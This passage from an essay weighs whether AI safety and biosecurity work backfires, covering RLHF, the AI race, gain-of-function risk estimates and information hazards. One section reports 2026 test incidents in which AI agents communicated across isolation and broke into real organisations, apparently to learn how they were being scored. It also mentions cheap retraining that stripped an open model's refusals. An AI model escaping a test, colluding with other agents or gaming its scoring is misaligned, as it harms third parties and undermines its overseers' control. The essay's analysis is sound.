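| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The extra investment that followed ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

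Losing even a few days of preparation can matter, because the benefit of a single project may also be small. Suppose that an extra year of preparation would cut the existential risk from AI by one percentage point. Losing four days would then add about 0.011 points, cancelling most of the 0.015 points that the invented project in the earlier example was expected to remove. Losing 16 weeks would add 0.3 points. RLHF may well have achieved far more than that project, but its benefit still has to be compared with the risk added by lost time.

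Christiano gave a reason to think the lost time matters little. If a discovery in 2018 brings everything after it forward by a week, the lost week comes from 2018, when very few people were doing anything to reduce the risk, rather than from the period just before the danger, when researchers have nearly dangerous systems to study. He expects most useful safety work to happen in that later period. If safety instead depends on slow theoretical work or on building institutions, a week lost early matters about as much as a week lost late.

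He also argued that withholding RLHF would only have delayed the rush, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested more suddenly. He compared the strategy to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes hurt more and voters resist new ones. One unconvinced commenter asked whether it would be better for everyone to decide not to rush at all, and pointed out that more capable AI would help reckless developers as well as careful ones.

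Other critics worried mainly that RLHF hides problems. It trains a model to avoid answers that look bad, but some bad answers look fine. Christiano replied that researchers can still study models trained without it. He also doubted that a company without RLHF would have looked for a deeper solution, since it could have patched the visible problems in cruder ways. He accepted that it would be a powerful objection if the whole approach could never lead to aligned systems, because most of the benefits would then be illusory.

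Another objection was that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because other people would have developed it anyway, or did harm by speeding up capabilities. He answered that most scientific work only makes things happen sooner, and that this matters a lot. The second half of the objection also fails, since the harm has to be weighed against the benefit before anyone can call the total negative. But his answer applies to harms as well as benefits, so someone who says that RLHF was bound to come can't discount the harm for that reason and still count the benefit in full.

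Christiano conceded that he had expected the next steps, such as debate, to start working on fairly small language models, and that he had underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100. This weakens his case because researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on methods better suited to small models.

### How much leakage is too much

Few alignment methods help only with alignment. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) models a fund for alignment research whose effect partly leaks into capabilities, and derives a critical level that the leakage has to stay below.

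A simpler version with invented figures shows why such a level exists. At the present pace, dangerous AI is ten years away, and the safety work needed to handle it will take twelve. A new fund speeds up safety work by 50%, so it takes eight years instead. If the fund's research also speeds up capabilities by 25%, dangerous AI arrives in eight years too. With a smaller speedup in capabilities, the safety work is finished in time, but with a larger one it is still too late, and the disaster happens sooner than it would have without the fund.

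The critical level depends on how much time is left and how much safety work remains. If dangerous AI is eleven years away instead of ten, the fund can tolerate a speed-up of 37.5%. If safety needs thirteen years instead of twelve, the limit falls to 15%. Both patterns also appear in the paper's more elaborate model. Leakage is therefore most dangerous when the deadline is close and much remains to be done, which is also when people feel the strongest need to act.

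The paper proposes that the fund should pay only for projects with a low measured correlation with general capabilities, using the measure that Ren and colleagues applied to safety benchmarks. This would screen out some research that is really about capabilities, but it could easily miss a case like RLHF. Christiano's critics mainly argue that RLHF made models easier to sell, which attracted money for building more intelligent ones. A method that makes a chatbot polite could have no correlation with tests of reasoning and still attract that money.

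### Obedient systems and dangerous technologies

Nielsen makes a broader argument about superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. He thinks that even successful alignment would leave the main danger in place, and that much alignment work brings that danger closer.

Nielsen starts from the idea that deep knowledge of nature can nearly always do harm as well as good. Quantum mechanics led to modern electronics and to nuclear weapons, and nobody could have had the first without making the second possible. A superintelligence would make such discoveries much faster. Some might be what Nielsen calls recipes for ruin, technologies that are cheap and easy to make and could kill most of humanity. Nobody knows of one today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is the idea that some discovery of roughly this kind is waiting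 to be made.

An aligned system might refuse to help anyone find or use a recipe for ruin, but Nielsen doesn't think such refusals will last. Armies will want systems without these limits, and so will many people who build open models or dislike censorship. Removing the limits is also cheap. He cites an experiment in which researchers spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open model so that it gave far more help with dangerous biology. "Understand reality as deeply as possible" is also a clearer target for developers than refusal, because people will never fully agree on what a system ought to refuse.

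Nielsen thinks the danger lies in the power that superintelligence gives to whoever directs it, and that it matters less whether that is a person or the machine itself. He compares alignment researchers to a swimmer with Olympic hopes who notices that her arms are weak. Stronger arms would help up to a point, but if she trains only her arms, she will become a worse swimmer.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives some support to the idea that alignment covers only part of the danger. It lists five ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Alignment research directly addresses one of them, a takeover by misaligned systems. The others are a person or group using obedient AI to seize power, a war to stop a rival from reaching AGI first, a series of shocks that wears society down until it collapses, and a gradual handover of decisions to machines that each do as they are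 told. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these dangers rest on different assumptions, so solving one would not remove the rest.

The natural reply is that good people would have superintelligent help too. Aligned systems could design vaccines, find flaws in software before criminals do, and monitor the equipment needed to make weapons. Nielsen calls a version of this the best response to his worries. Societies have usually let people innovate and dealt with problems as they arose, and he expects this approach to keep working in the short term.

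He doubts that we can defend against every new danger in time. Defence can cost far more than attack. One person can start a fire for free, but by one estimate Americans spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fire. They can bear this because a fire destroys buildings and not the whole country. If one technology turns out to be much more destructive and equally hard to defend against, successful defence against every other danger won't help.

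Readers have also suggested that developers could align a superintelligence to a principle such as never creating technology that human institutions can't keep up with. A superintelligence should be able to foresee such dangers early, as people often do. Physicists, for example, thought of the nuclear chain reaction before anyone had discovered fission. The plan would work if every superintelligence followed the principle, or if the first one could stop the others, but a system that could stop the others would have to override governments. The AI researcher Steve Byrnes told Nielsen that if a single system does end up in charge of everything, whether it is aligned matters more than anything else. Nielsen accepts that alignment would be needed in that case, but thinks plenty of people will always work on it.

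Nielsen argues persuasively that alignment isn't enough. The claim that alignment research does harm also requires that it bring superintelligence forward by enough time to matter, which was the issue in the dispute over RLHF. Suppose again that a year of preparation is worth one percentage point of risk. An alignment programme that removed one point of risk from misaligned systems would then have to bring superintelligence forward by more than a year to do net harm. Even Habryka's guess for the effect of ChatGPT was about two to four months.

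Nielsen would probably answer that those guesses cover a single product, while the whole field of alignment has made it possible to sell powerful AI. That is a fair reply, but it conflicts with his view that alignment is "market-supplied safety", which companies will pay for because customers demand it. If so, the companies would have made their products saleable without outside help, and one more alignment researcher speeds up AI development very little. His claim about the market is a good reason to work on something else, such as institutions and defences that no company will pay for, but it gives more support to the view that extra alignment research is useless than to the view that it is harmful.

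Nielsen nevertheless believes that many individual alignment researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have raised the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster, though he adds that he has never hoped so desperately to be wrong. He suggests that people ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or builds society's capacity outside them.

### Companies founded out of concern about AI

Christiano thought the strongest argument for harm was that people worried about safety had helped to train large language models in the first place, not that they had worked on RLHF. The same worry recurs in the early history of the three leading AI companies.

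Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, said in a 2011 interview that AI was his number one risk for the century. He and his co-founder Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel, who became an important early investor, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and its founders asked for an ethics board as part of the deal.

OpenAI began the next year, partly in response. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk, later made public through Musk's lawsuit against the company, Sam Altman wrote that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined its board. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI, in part because they disagreed with its approach to safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021.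 Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to research on existential risk, led its first round of investment.

In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky might have done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, by interesting many people in the subject, helping DeepMind get funding when few investors would consider it, and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing a critic, so this is weak evidence of how much Yudkowsky mattered, but others have also said that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funding.

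Critics argue that people who feared an AI race kept joining it. The founders of each new company hoped it would be more careful than the last, but each added another competitor. Habryka was especially worried that ChatGPT had drawn in Google and Microsoft, which he considered less careful than the specialised companies. In the critics' view, concern about safety motivated the competition that now makes safety harder, and people with that concern provided some of the money.

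Defenders answer that somebody was going to build these systems, and that if careful people had stayed away, people who didn't care about the risk would have led the field. They think who is in charge matters more than a slight delay. Others ask what difference the careful people made. Amodei helped to lead OpenAI's work on scaling up language models, and one critic thinks that without it, a system like ChatGPT might never have appeared.

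Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the logic of such races with a simple game. They write about nations, but companies face much the same choice. If both sides hold back, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, and both end up with less than if they had held back. (Only the order of the numbers matters.)

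People who favour racing think this describes the real situation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum disagree, because racing makes a catastrophe more likely for everyone, including the winner, and gives safety research less time. Racing also makes the other side more likely to race. Founders of a new company who treat their rivals' plans as fixed ignore this last effect.

The documents show that safety was among the founders' reasons, but not how much sooner powerful AI will arrive as a result, or how a world without these companies would have handled it. Hassabis had wanted to build AI since long before he met Thiel, and Google already had a large research group. But starting a major AI company surely has a much larger effect, good or bad, than publishing a training method. Anyone who starts one for the sake of safety should have a stronger argument than "someone else would have done it."

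### Tests that reached real organisations

Developers need to know how dangerous a model is before they release it, so they test whether it can break into computer systems. In 2026, some of these tests caused the kind of damage they were meant to predict.

Between July 11 and 13, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which disclosed the intrusion on July 16. According to the technical report OpenAI published that August, the company found on July 20 that its agents were the likely culprits and moved to contain them. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, investigated independently and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack, and they seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scoring them.

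On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests the company had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency reported that the incidents went back to April and that malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

Both companies changed their practices. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training for two weeks. Its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

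These cases prove that safety testing can harm people who never agreed to take part, but not that it does more harm than good. Without the tests, the companies might have released the same models knowing less about them, and customers could have caused similar break-ins on a larger scale. The pauses were also a response to what the tests revealed. But better-isolated tests would have produced most of the same information without any victims.

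The victim announced the first attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and the earliest of Anthropic's incidents took about three months to become public. A developer who learns about an escape that late can't rely on stopping the test in time. The models did limited damage in 2026, partly because they weren't capable enough to do more. The same mistake with a far more capable model could do much more damage, and developers will have even stronger reasons to test that model.

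### Whether harm is the larger worry

In 2021 a reader asked Christiano to imagine that a hundred years had passed and his research had clearly been bad for the world. What had gone wrong? He gave five answers, starting with the likeliest:

1. He had crowded out people who would have done the work better, or made the field look confused or already under control.
2. He had persuaded people of something false. If he is 80% sure of a view and wins others over to it, there is still a 20% chance that he has misled them.
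3. He had given respectable cover to irresponsible projects that claimed to be working on alignment.
4. He had made people worry less about alignment, so that they invested less in it.
5. What he called alignment had brought dangerous AI much closer, because developers needed his methods to build it or to profit from it.

He then said that this was usually the wrong thing to worry about. When someone is seriously trying to do good, the possibility that their work doesn't matter is typically far more important than the possibility that it does harm. He thought effective altruists often made a large quantitative error here. Greatly changing the world usually takes a lot of effort, so it is unlikely to happen as a side effect of something else. If a predicted side effect looks big enough to cancel a project's benefits, the project was probably pointless anyway.

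Christiano's point is only about harms that people can predict, from projects carefully designed to do good. He guesses that about half of all well-meant actions make the world worse in the end, through chains of events that nobody could foresee. He also thinks that the average project does fairly large harm compared with its benefits.

A hypothetical project has a 90% chance of doing nothing, an 8% chance of helping and a 2% chance of doing harm. Its funder could either remove the chance of harm or improve the plan so that a tenth of the cases where it would do nothing become cases where it helps. Improving the plan adds nine percentage points to the chance of helping, while the other option removes only two points of harm. Removing the harm is therefore worth more only if the harm would be over 4.5 times as large as the benefit. So Christiano's view depends on accidental harms rarely being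 much larger than the intended benefits.

He made exceptions for attempts to gain political power or influence and for undermining other people's plans, where the numbers are different. He was also sympathetic to extreme caution in biosecurity, where making things worse seems easier than making them better.

Someone replied that AI itself began as this sort of well-meant project. Its pioneers thought intelligence was good and tried to create more of it, yet the result could be terrible. People doing similar work in the same field should therefore watch for similar mistakes. The critic agreed that having no effect was the more important possibility, but people already put far more thought into avoiding that, so an occasional reminder about harm seemed worthwhile. Christiano had no objection to people sometimes asking whether they were making things worse. He thought effective altruists needed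 the reminder less than most, and he didn't want tentative arguments to paralyse them.

On speeding up AI, he argued that even if he tried full-time to advance capabilities, he would be a small part of a huge effort, whereas he is a much larger part of alignment research, which needs more time. Suppose 100 alignment researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers are all equally productive. In a year, one alignment researcher moves alignment forward by 1% of a year, or about 3.7 days. If everything they found were equally useful for capabilities, it would move capabilities forward by less than an hour.

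A critic replied that the people are not equally productive. If alignment researchers are right about the risk, they have understood something important about AI that most of the field has missed, and that insight might also make them unusually good at advancing it. Christiano may also overestimate how obvious his ideas are to others. If the researcher in the example were 50 times as useful to capabilities as an ordinary engineer, the hour of lost time would become nearly two days. That is still less than 3.7 days, but it is no longer negligible, and the work would do net harm if losing a day did more than twice as much harm as a day of alignment progress did good.

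The founding of the AI companies is a harder case for Christiano than RLHF, but it doesn't refute him. Their founders deliberately set out to change the world, raising enormous sums and working for years to do it. If they were wrong about the direction, the harm would be as large as the effort. His argument therefore offers much less reassurance to someone who plans to reduce the risk by building the most powerful AI system in the world than to a researcher whose method might speed up AI slightly as a by-product.

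## How biosecurity research can raise the risk it studies

Christiano usually considers accidental harm the smaller worry, but he made an exception for biosecurity. Two features of biology make it easier for protective research to backfire. Defenders often have to handle the thing they are defending against. Someone who tests a vaccine against a virus, for example, has to grow the virus and could catch it. Researchers also can't take back a discovery once it is published, so a method for making a virus more dangerous will still be available in thirty years, when the equipment may be cheaper and more people may know how to use it.

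The size of the risk from engineered pandemics makes this more serious. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports that Toby Ord puts the existential risk over the next hundred years at 3% from engineered pandemics and 0.01% from natural ones. Both figures are personal judgements, but if they are roughly right, a research programme that abolished natural pandemics but raised the engineered risk from 3% to 3.01% would leave the total existential risk from pandemics unchanged.

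### Making flu viruses more contagious

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made the bird flu virus H5N1 contagious between mammals. The natural virus had killed nearly 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread reliably from person to person. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who runs laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached much the same result by a different method. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* recounts that the American government had paid for the work, and that its biosecurity advisers then recommended against publishing it. Both papers came out in 2012, after months of argument and some revisions.

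People usually call such experiments gain-of-function research, though the term also covers much harmless work. Supporters expected the results to show which genetic changes make flu viruses contagious among people. Scientists could then look for those changes in the huge numbers of flu viruses that circulate in birds and pigs, and prepare vaccines against the strains that have them.

*Influenza Gain-of-Function Experiments* (Schultz-Cherry, Webby and colleagues, 2014) describes a case where gain-of-function research influenced which vaccine strain experts at the World Health Organization chose to develop first. Cambodia had 11 human cases of H5N1 between 2005 and 2012, then 26 in 2013. The experts already had reason to want a new strain, because cases were rising and the viruses had drifted away from the existing vaccine strains. Some of the new viruses also carried changes that experiments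 had linked to spread between mammals, and the experts gave priority to a strain based on one of these viruses. No pandemic followed, so nobody knows whether they chose well.

Critics think the benefits rarely go further than this. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, point out that the same genetic change can have different effects in different viruses, and that nobody has identified a pandemic flu strain before it caused a pandemic. Some countries were stockpiling H5N1 vaccine before the experiments, and Lipsitch and Inglesby saw no effect on those preparations afterwards. Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017), in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?*, found that the expected benefits had still not materialised.

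Lipsitch and Inglesby also argue that these experiments should be compared with other uses of the same money. A funder who turns one down can support other flu research, or vaccines and treatments directly, and that work could produce unexpected discoveries too. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) apply a similar test from the Nuremberg Code, a set of principles for experiments on people. Under that test, a risk to human life is acceptable only if the benefits are large enough to offset it and no safer method could achieve them.

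### Two estimates of the same danger

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, a health security specialist, estimated how many deaths a year of this work would cause on average. They used four inputs:

- American laboratories handling dangerous agents reported 4 infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels, over 2,044 laboratory-years. This gives a 0.2% chance of an infection per laboratory per year.
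- If a worker catches a contagious flu virus, there is a 5% to 60% chance that it spreads out of control.
- Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, which was then about 7 billion.
- The virus might kill anywhere from 1% to 60% of those it infects.

The first two inputs give a chance of between 0.01% and 0.1% per laboratory-year of starting a pandemic. The other two give a death toll of between 20 million and 1.6 billion. The expected toll is therefore between 2,000 and 1.6 million deaths for each year that one laboratory does the work. (These are the corrected figures from Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby*. Many later accounts repeat the original ones, which were somewhat lower.)

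The authors called this an illustration and listed reasons it might be wrong. It could be too high because most such work happens in laboratories with extra precautions, and because a virus that spreads between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research, may not spread between people. It could also be too low, because some countries have weaker safety standards than the United States and because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other safety levels, which makes the infection rate look lower than it was.

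Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, answered that the calculation ignored the precautions in his own laboratory. He started from the same American records and reduced the risk step by step:

| Reason for the reduction | Risk divided by about |
|---|---|
| None of the reported infections involved a virus, and only ten people have access to the laboratory | 14 |
| Sealed cabinets, protective clothing, training and working in pairs | 10 |
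| Vaccinated staff | 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 |
| Vaccinated and treated people give off less virus | 100 |
| Quarantine after an exposure | 100 |
| The virus has adapted to ferrets rather than people | 2 |

Together these divide the risk by roughly 40 million. By Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, one laboratory would start a pandemic once every 1,000 to 10,000 years. Fouchier concluded that an infection in his laboratory would spread to others less than once in 33 billion years, and noted that the Earth is about 5 billion years old. He declared that he worked in the field and held a related patent.

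Most of the gap comes from the three round numbers in the table, which together divide the risk by 100,000. Fouchier had reasons for each, but he had not measured any of them in his laboratory. Dropping all three is unfair to him, since sealed cabinets and quarantine surely help, but if we do so and keep his other reductions, an escape would happen about once in 330,000 years. Even at that rate, the death tolls that Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed imply between 60 and 4,800 expected deaths per laboratory-year.

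Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, called the first of the round numbers arbitrary and objected to most of the other steps. By a standard statistical rule, a record of no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 in 2,044, or about 0.15%, not far below their original 0.2%. Workers in several other countries had caught viruses in high-security laboratories. Many of the infected workers in the records had probably been vaccinated or treated already, so Fouchier was counting that protection twice. From clinical data, Lipsitch and Inglesby thought vaccines and drugs would make an infected person 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times.

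Their best objection is that some accidents happen outside the secure laboratory, where its precautions don't apply. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014, staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they believed it was harmless or didn't know it was contaminated, so the people who received it had no reason to take special care. If even one accident in a thousand bypasses the precautions this way, the precautions can't reduce the total risk by more than a factor of a thousand, however good they are. Fouchier multiplied the reductions together, which assumes that every accident has to get past all of the precautions.

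Fouchier also thought a virus adapted to ferrets would be much less dangerous to people. That may be true, but it weakens the case for doing the experiments. If only a quarter of the viruses that scientists make contagious in ferrets would be dangerous to people, the risk falls to a quarter of the original estimate. But health officials who use the results to decide which wild viruses to worry about will be wrong three times out of four.

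The American government later commissioned a risk assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, the assessment put the yearly chance of a pandemic from accidents in American laboratories at between 0.002% and 0.1%. That paper doubles the figure to allow for deliberate misuse and multiplies it by four to cover the rest of the world, which gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year. If that risk stayed constant for a century, the chance of at least one such pandemic would be between 1.6% and 55%. The range is very wide, but Fouchier's figure is far below even the bottom of it.

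Viruses have escaped from laboratories. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts more than 50 documented accidental exposures to high-consequence pathogens between 1975 and 2016, including three SARS outbreaks that began in laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. These accidents killed few people. But in 2017, fourteen laboratories were working on bird flu modified to spread through the air between mammals, and a small yearly risk of escape at each one adds up.

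Even in the worst case estimated, 1.6 billion deaths, more than three quarters of the world's population would survive. Such a pandemic would be the worst disaster in history and could do lasting damage to civilisation, but most of the existential risk probably comes from the knowledge the experiments produce. Laboratory containment can't stop someone from building on the published results to cause a far worse pandemic.

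### American policy since 2025

The United States paused funding for some of this research in 2014 and resumed it in 2017 under a new review system. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that ended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in countries of concern such as China and Iran, and suspended it elsewhere until officials wrote a new policy. The policy was due in 120 days but took more than a year.

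Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* summarises the resulting policy, dated July 20, 2026. Earlier rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens and types of experiment. The new policy can apply to work on any biological agent if the work could produce one of several outcomes, such as making the agent more harmful or contagious, and this could seriously harm society. The government will not fund a project that aims at such an outcome, achieves it, or has a substantial risk of doing so. A project that only has the potential to produce one may go ahead if an independent federal board finds that it doesn't meet the policy's definition of prohibited research.

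A lot therefore depends on the difference between a substantial risk and a mere potential, and scientists have to make the first judgement about their own projects. A narrow reading would let the most dangerous work continue, while a broad one could stop useful research. One of the listed outcomes is making vaccines less effective, but Schultz-Cherry and colleagues say that decades of laboratory studies of how flu viruses evade immunity have helped experts choose each year's vaccine.

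CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports a similar complaint from the American Society for Microbiology, which warned that the policy would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. One of the society's officers wanted the government to spend money on safer facilities and training instead. The policy says it doesn't ban the development of essential medical products. Officials planned to put it into effect in mid-November 2026. For now it covers only federally funded research, though a working group is to consider rules for private research. If the work moves to a private or foreign laboratory with weaker precautions, the ban could leave the world no safer.

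### Collecting unknown animal viruses

Virus hunters look for dangerous viruses that already exist in nature. In October 2021 the United States Agency for International Development (USAID) launched DEEP VZN, a $125 million programme to find unknown animal viruses that might infect people. It followed a decade-long programme called PREDICT. According to Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled*, the plan was to train staff in 12 countries over five years to collect and analyse viruses safely and to work out how to prevent pandemics.

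In his testimony to Congress, *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction* (2021), Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, objected to efforts to predict which viruses could cause pandemics. As Said (2021) summarises it in *Pandemic virus prediction*, he sees mail-order DNA as a greater danger than a collector getting infected in a bat cave or a virus leaking from the laboratory that receives the sample. Once scientists have shown that a particular virus could cause a pandemic and published its genome, other people can make it from mail-order DNA without collecting a sample.

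At a Senate hearing the next year, reported by The Federalist (2022), a conservative American magazine, Esvelt estimated that 30,000 people with doctorates in the United States alone could do so. Almost none of them would want to. But suppose each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of trying and succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 3% a year, or 26% over ten years. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one. The example shows why Esvelt pays so much attention to the number of people with access, since a laboratory can improve its own security but cannot control what people elsewhere do.

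He also thinks career incentives encourage risky research. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that top journals publish controversial findings, which rewards researchers for identifying viruses that could cause pandemics, and that he had seen no comparably strong incentive against it. This does no harm in most of science, where it is nearly always better to know.

Supporters of virus hunting can reply that some viruses will jump from animals such as bats to people whether or not anyone studies them, and that a few years' warning could save millions of lives. But that benefit depends on predicting which viruses will make the jump, and the experience with flu is discouraging. An animal population may carry a great many viruses, only a few of which will ever infect people. Even if vaccine developers know which ones look dangerous, they can't test whether a vaccine protects people until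 somebody catches the disease. A malicious person needs only one virus that works, whether or not it would ever have infected people naturally.

DEEP VZN ended before it began any field work, after receiving about a tenth of its budget. BMJ Group reports that in December 2021 two White House biosecurity officials, Jason Matheny and Daniel Gastfriend, privately advised the head of USAID to shut it down. Senator Jim Risch blocked its funding because he thought the agency couldn't keep the viruses secure. In a May 2023 letter published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, he refused to lift his hold and wrote that he was still not convinced the programme was an effective use of foreign aid. USAID told Senate staff that July that it was closing the programme, and later said the decision reflected "the relative risks and impact of our programming".

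We can't tell from that statement whether Esvelt's argument persuaded anyone at USAID or whether the agency gave up on getting the money. The cancellation also had a downside, because laboratory staff who can recognise an outbreak in their own country are useful whether or not anybody ranks wild viruses by how dangerous they look. A better-designed programme could have trained them and left out the rest.

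### Warnings that reach the wrong people

Attempts to warn people can also create information hazards, the risks that come from spreading true information. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying in public how easy such weapons were to make. Alan Cullison, a reporter for the *Wall Street Journal*, found the memo on a computer he bought in Kabul after the Taliban fled in 2001.

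This is the clearest known case of a warning that gave an enemy an idea, but the harm it did is harder to judge. Al-Qaeda recruited a few scientists and tried to produce anthrax, but as far as anyone knows it never had a working weapon. The same public worry also led governments to stockpile vaccines and drugs. The officials who raised the alarm may have done more good than harm, but they had no way of knowing that al-Qaeda was paying attention. The memo was found two years later, by luck, and there may well be others that nobody has found.

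In December 2024, 38 scientists had to decide whether to publish a warning about "mirror life", a danger that few people had heard of. Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand, and all known organisms use the same form of each. Chemists can already make some of the opposite forms, and a mirror bacterium would be built entirely from them. The scientists, some of whom had previously hoped to make one, feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants would largely fail to recognise it, and that it could spread widely because natural predators couldn't digest it. They published an article in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages, asking researchers not to create such an organism and funders not to pay for attempts.

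The case for speaking out was much stronger here than for most biological threats. Nobody could make a mirror bacterium, and the authors thought doing so would take at least another decade and a great deal of money, so a terrorist group learned little it could use. The people most likely to create the danger were well-meaning scientists who didn't know about it, and the only way to stop them was to tell them. Any one of the 38 authors could also have broken the silence by publishing alone (a form of the unilateralist's curse).

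The reaction was encouraging. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss the risk, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Much of the remaining disagreement is about which research to restrict, because individual mirror molecules could make useful drugs, but some of the tools for making them might also help someone build a cell. The American policy of July 2026 may help because it is based on outcomes, so it could plausibly cover an organism that doesn't exist yet, which a list of known pathogens would miss.

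None of this proves that publishing was right, because if the warning gives somebody a harmful idea, the effects may not show for decades. But the researchers could identify specific people who would act differently in response, which isn't possible for most warnings. Asking people to stop doing something is better than announcing that terrorists could easily do it, especially if nobody has checked whether that is true.

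### Checking whether a threat is real

Fears about biological risk can sometimes be tested. Many people fear that AI chatbots will help untrained people make biological weapons, partly because the models do so well on written biology tests. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested performance in the laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, and gave them five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus, without asking anyone to make a dangerous one.

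The participants worked alone, without a teacher or written protocol, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the ordinary internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with certain safety filters switched off. The main outcome was how many people in each group finished the three central tasks.

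In the chatbot group, 4 people succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 in the internet group (6.6%). So few people succeeded that we can learn almost nothing from the difference. The results are compatible with chatbots cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

Hong and colleagues therefore looked at the smaller steps. The chatbot group did better on 21 of the 22 steps, and 69% of its members grew cells, compared with 55% of the other group. Using a statistical model that combined all the tasks, they estimated that chatbots raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this model after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate is weaker evidence than the main comparison. The chatbots often gave wrong answers on the task that depended most on precise details, and both groups named YouTube as the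 most helpful resource.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn novices into competent virologists in eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, a group with a year to practise, or the 30,000 people in Esvelt's estimate, who already have the skills. A reader who saw only the headline result could easily become too relaxed. The models' test scores, though, would have caused too much alarm on their own, and might have led someone to spend 2025 publicising a danger that hardly existed yet. Hong and colleagues also got their answer without creating the threat they were studying, which the bird flu experiments could not do.

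### Defences that don't depend on dangerous knowledge

Some defences don't require anyone to find out how to make a worse pathogen. An attacker would learn very little from ventilation research about how to cause a pandemic. These defences also help against colds and flu, which can offset part of their cost before any catastrophe. But they may not do much against extinction, which requires a pathogen far worse than the ones people have tested them on.

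Cleaner indoor air has some of the most direct evidence. In a hospital in Lima, Escombe and colleagues (2009) passed air from a tuberculosis ward through cages of guinea pigs. Untreated air infected 35% of the animals, compared with 9.5% when ultraviolet lamps were on near the ward's ceiling. The lamps offer limited protection because people don't spend all day under them. When American researchers installed similar lights in schools in the 1940s, measles spread much less in some schools but not in others, possibly because the children were catching it on the bus.

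A simple model of an epidemic shows how much more would be necessary in a catastrophe. Let R be the number of people each case infects when nobody is immune. If people mix evenly and don't change their behaviour, the share of the population that eventually catches the disease, z, satisfies

$$z = 1 - e^{-Rz}$$

and an epidemic dies out if R is below 1. Suppose cleaner air halves R everywhere. A flu virus with an R of 1.5 would have infected 58% of people, and now it can't spread at all. A pathogen with an R of 6 would have infected nearly everyone, and now it infects 94%. The same filters and lamps that would end flu epidemics would hardly dent the second one, though they would slow it down and give people time to do something else.

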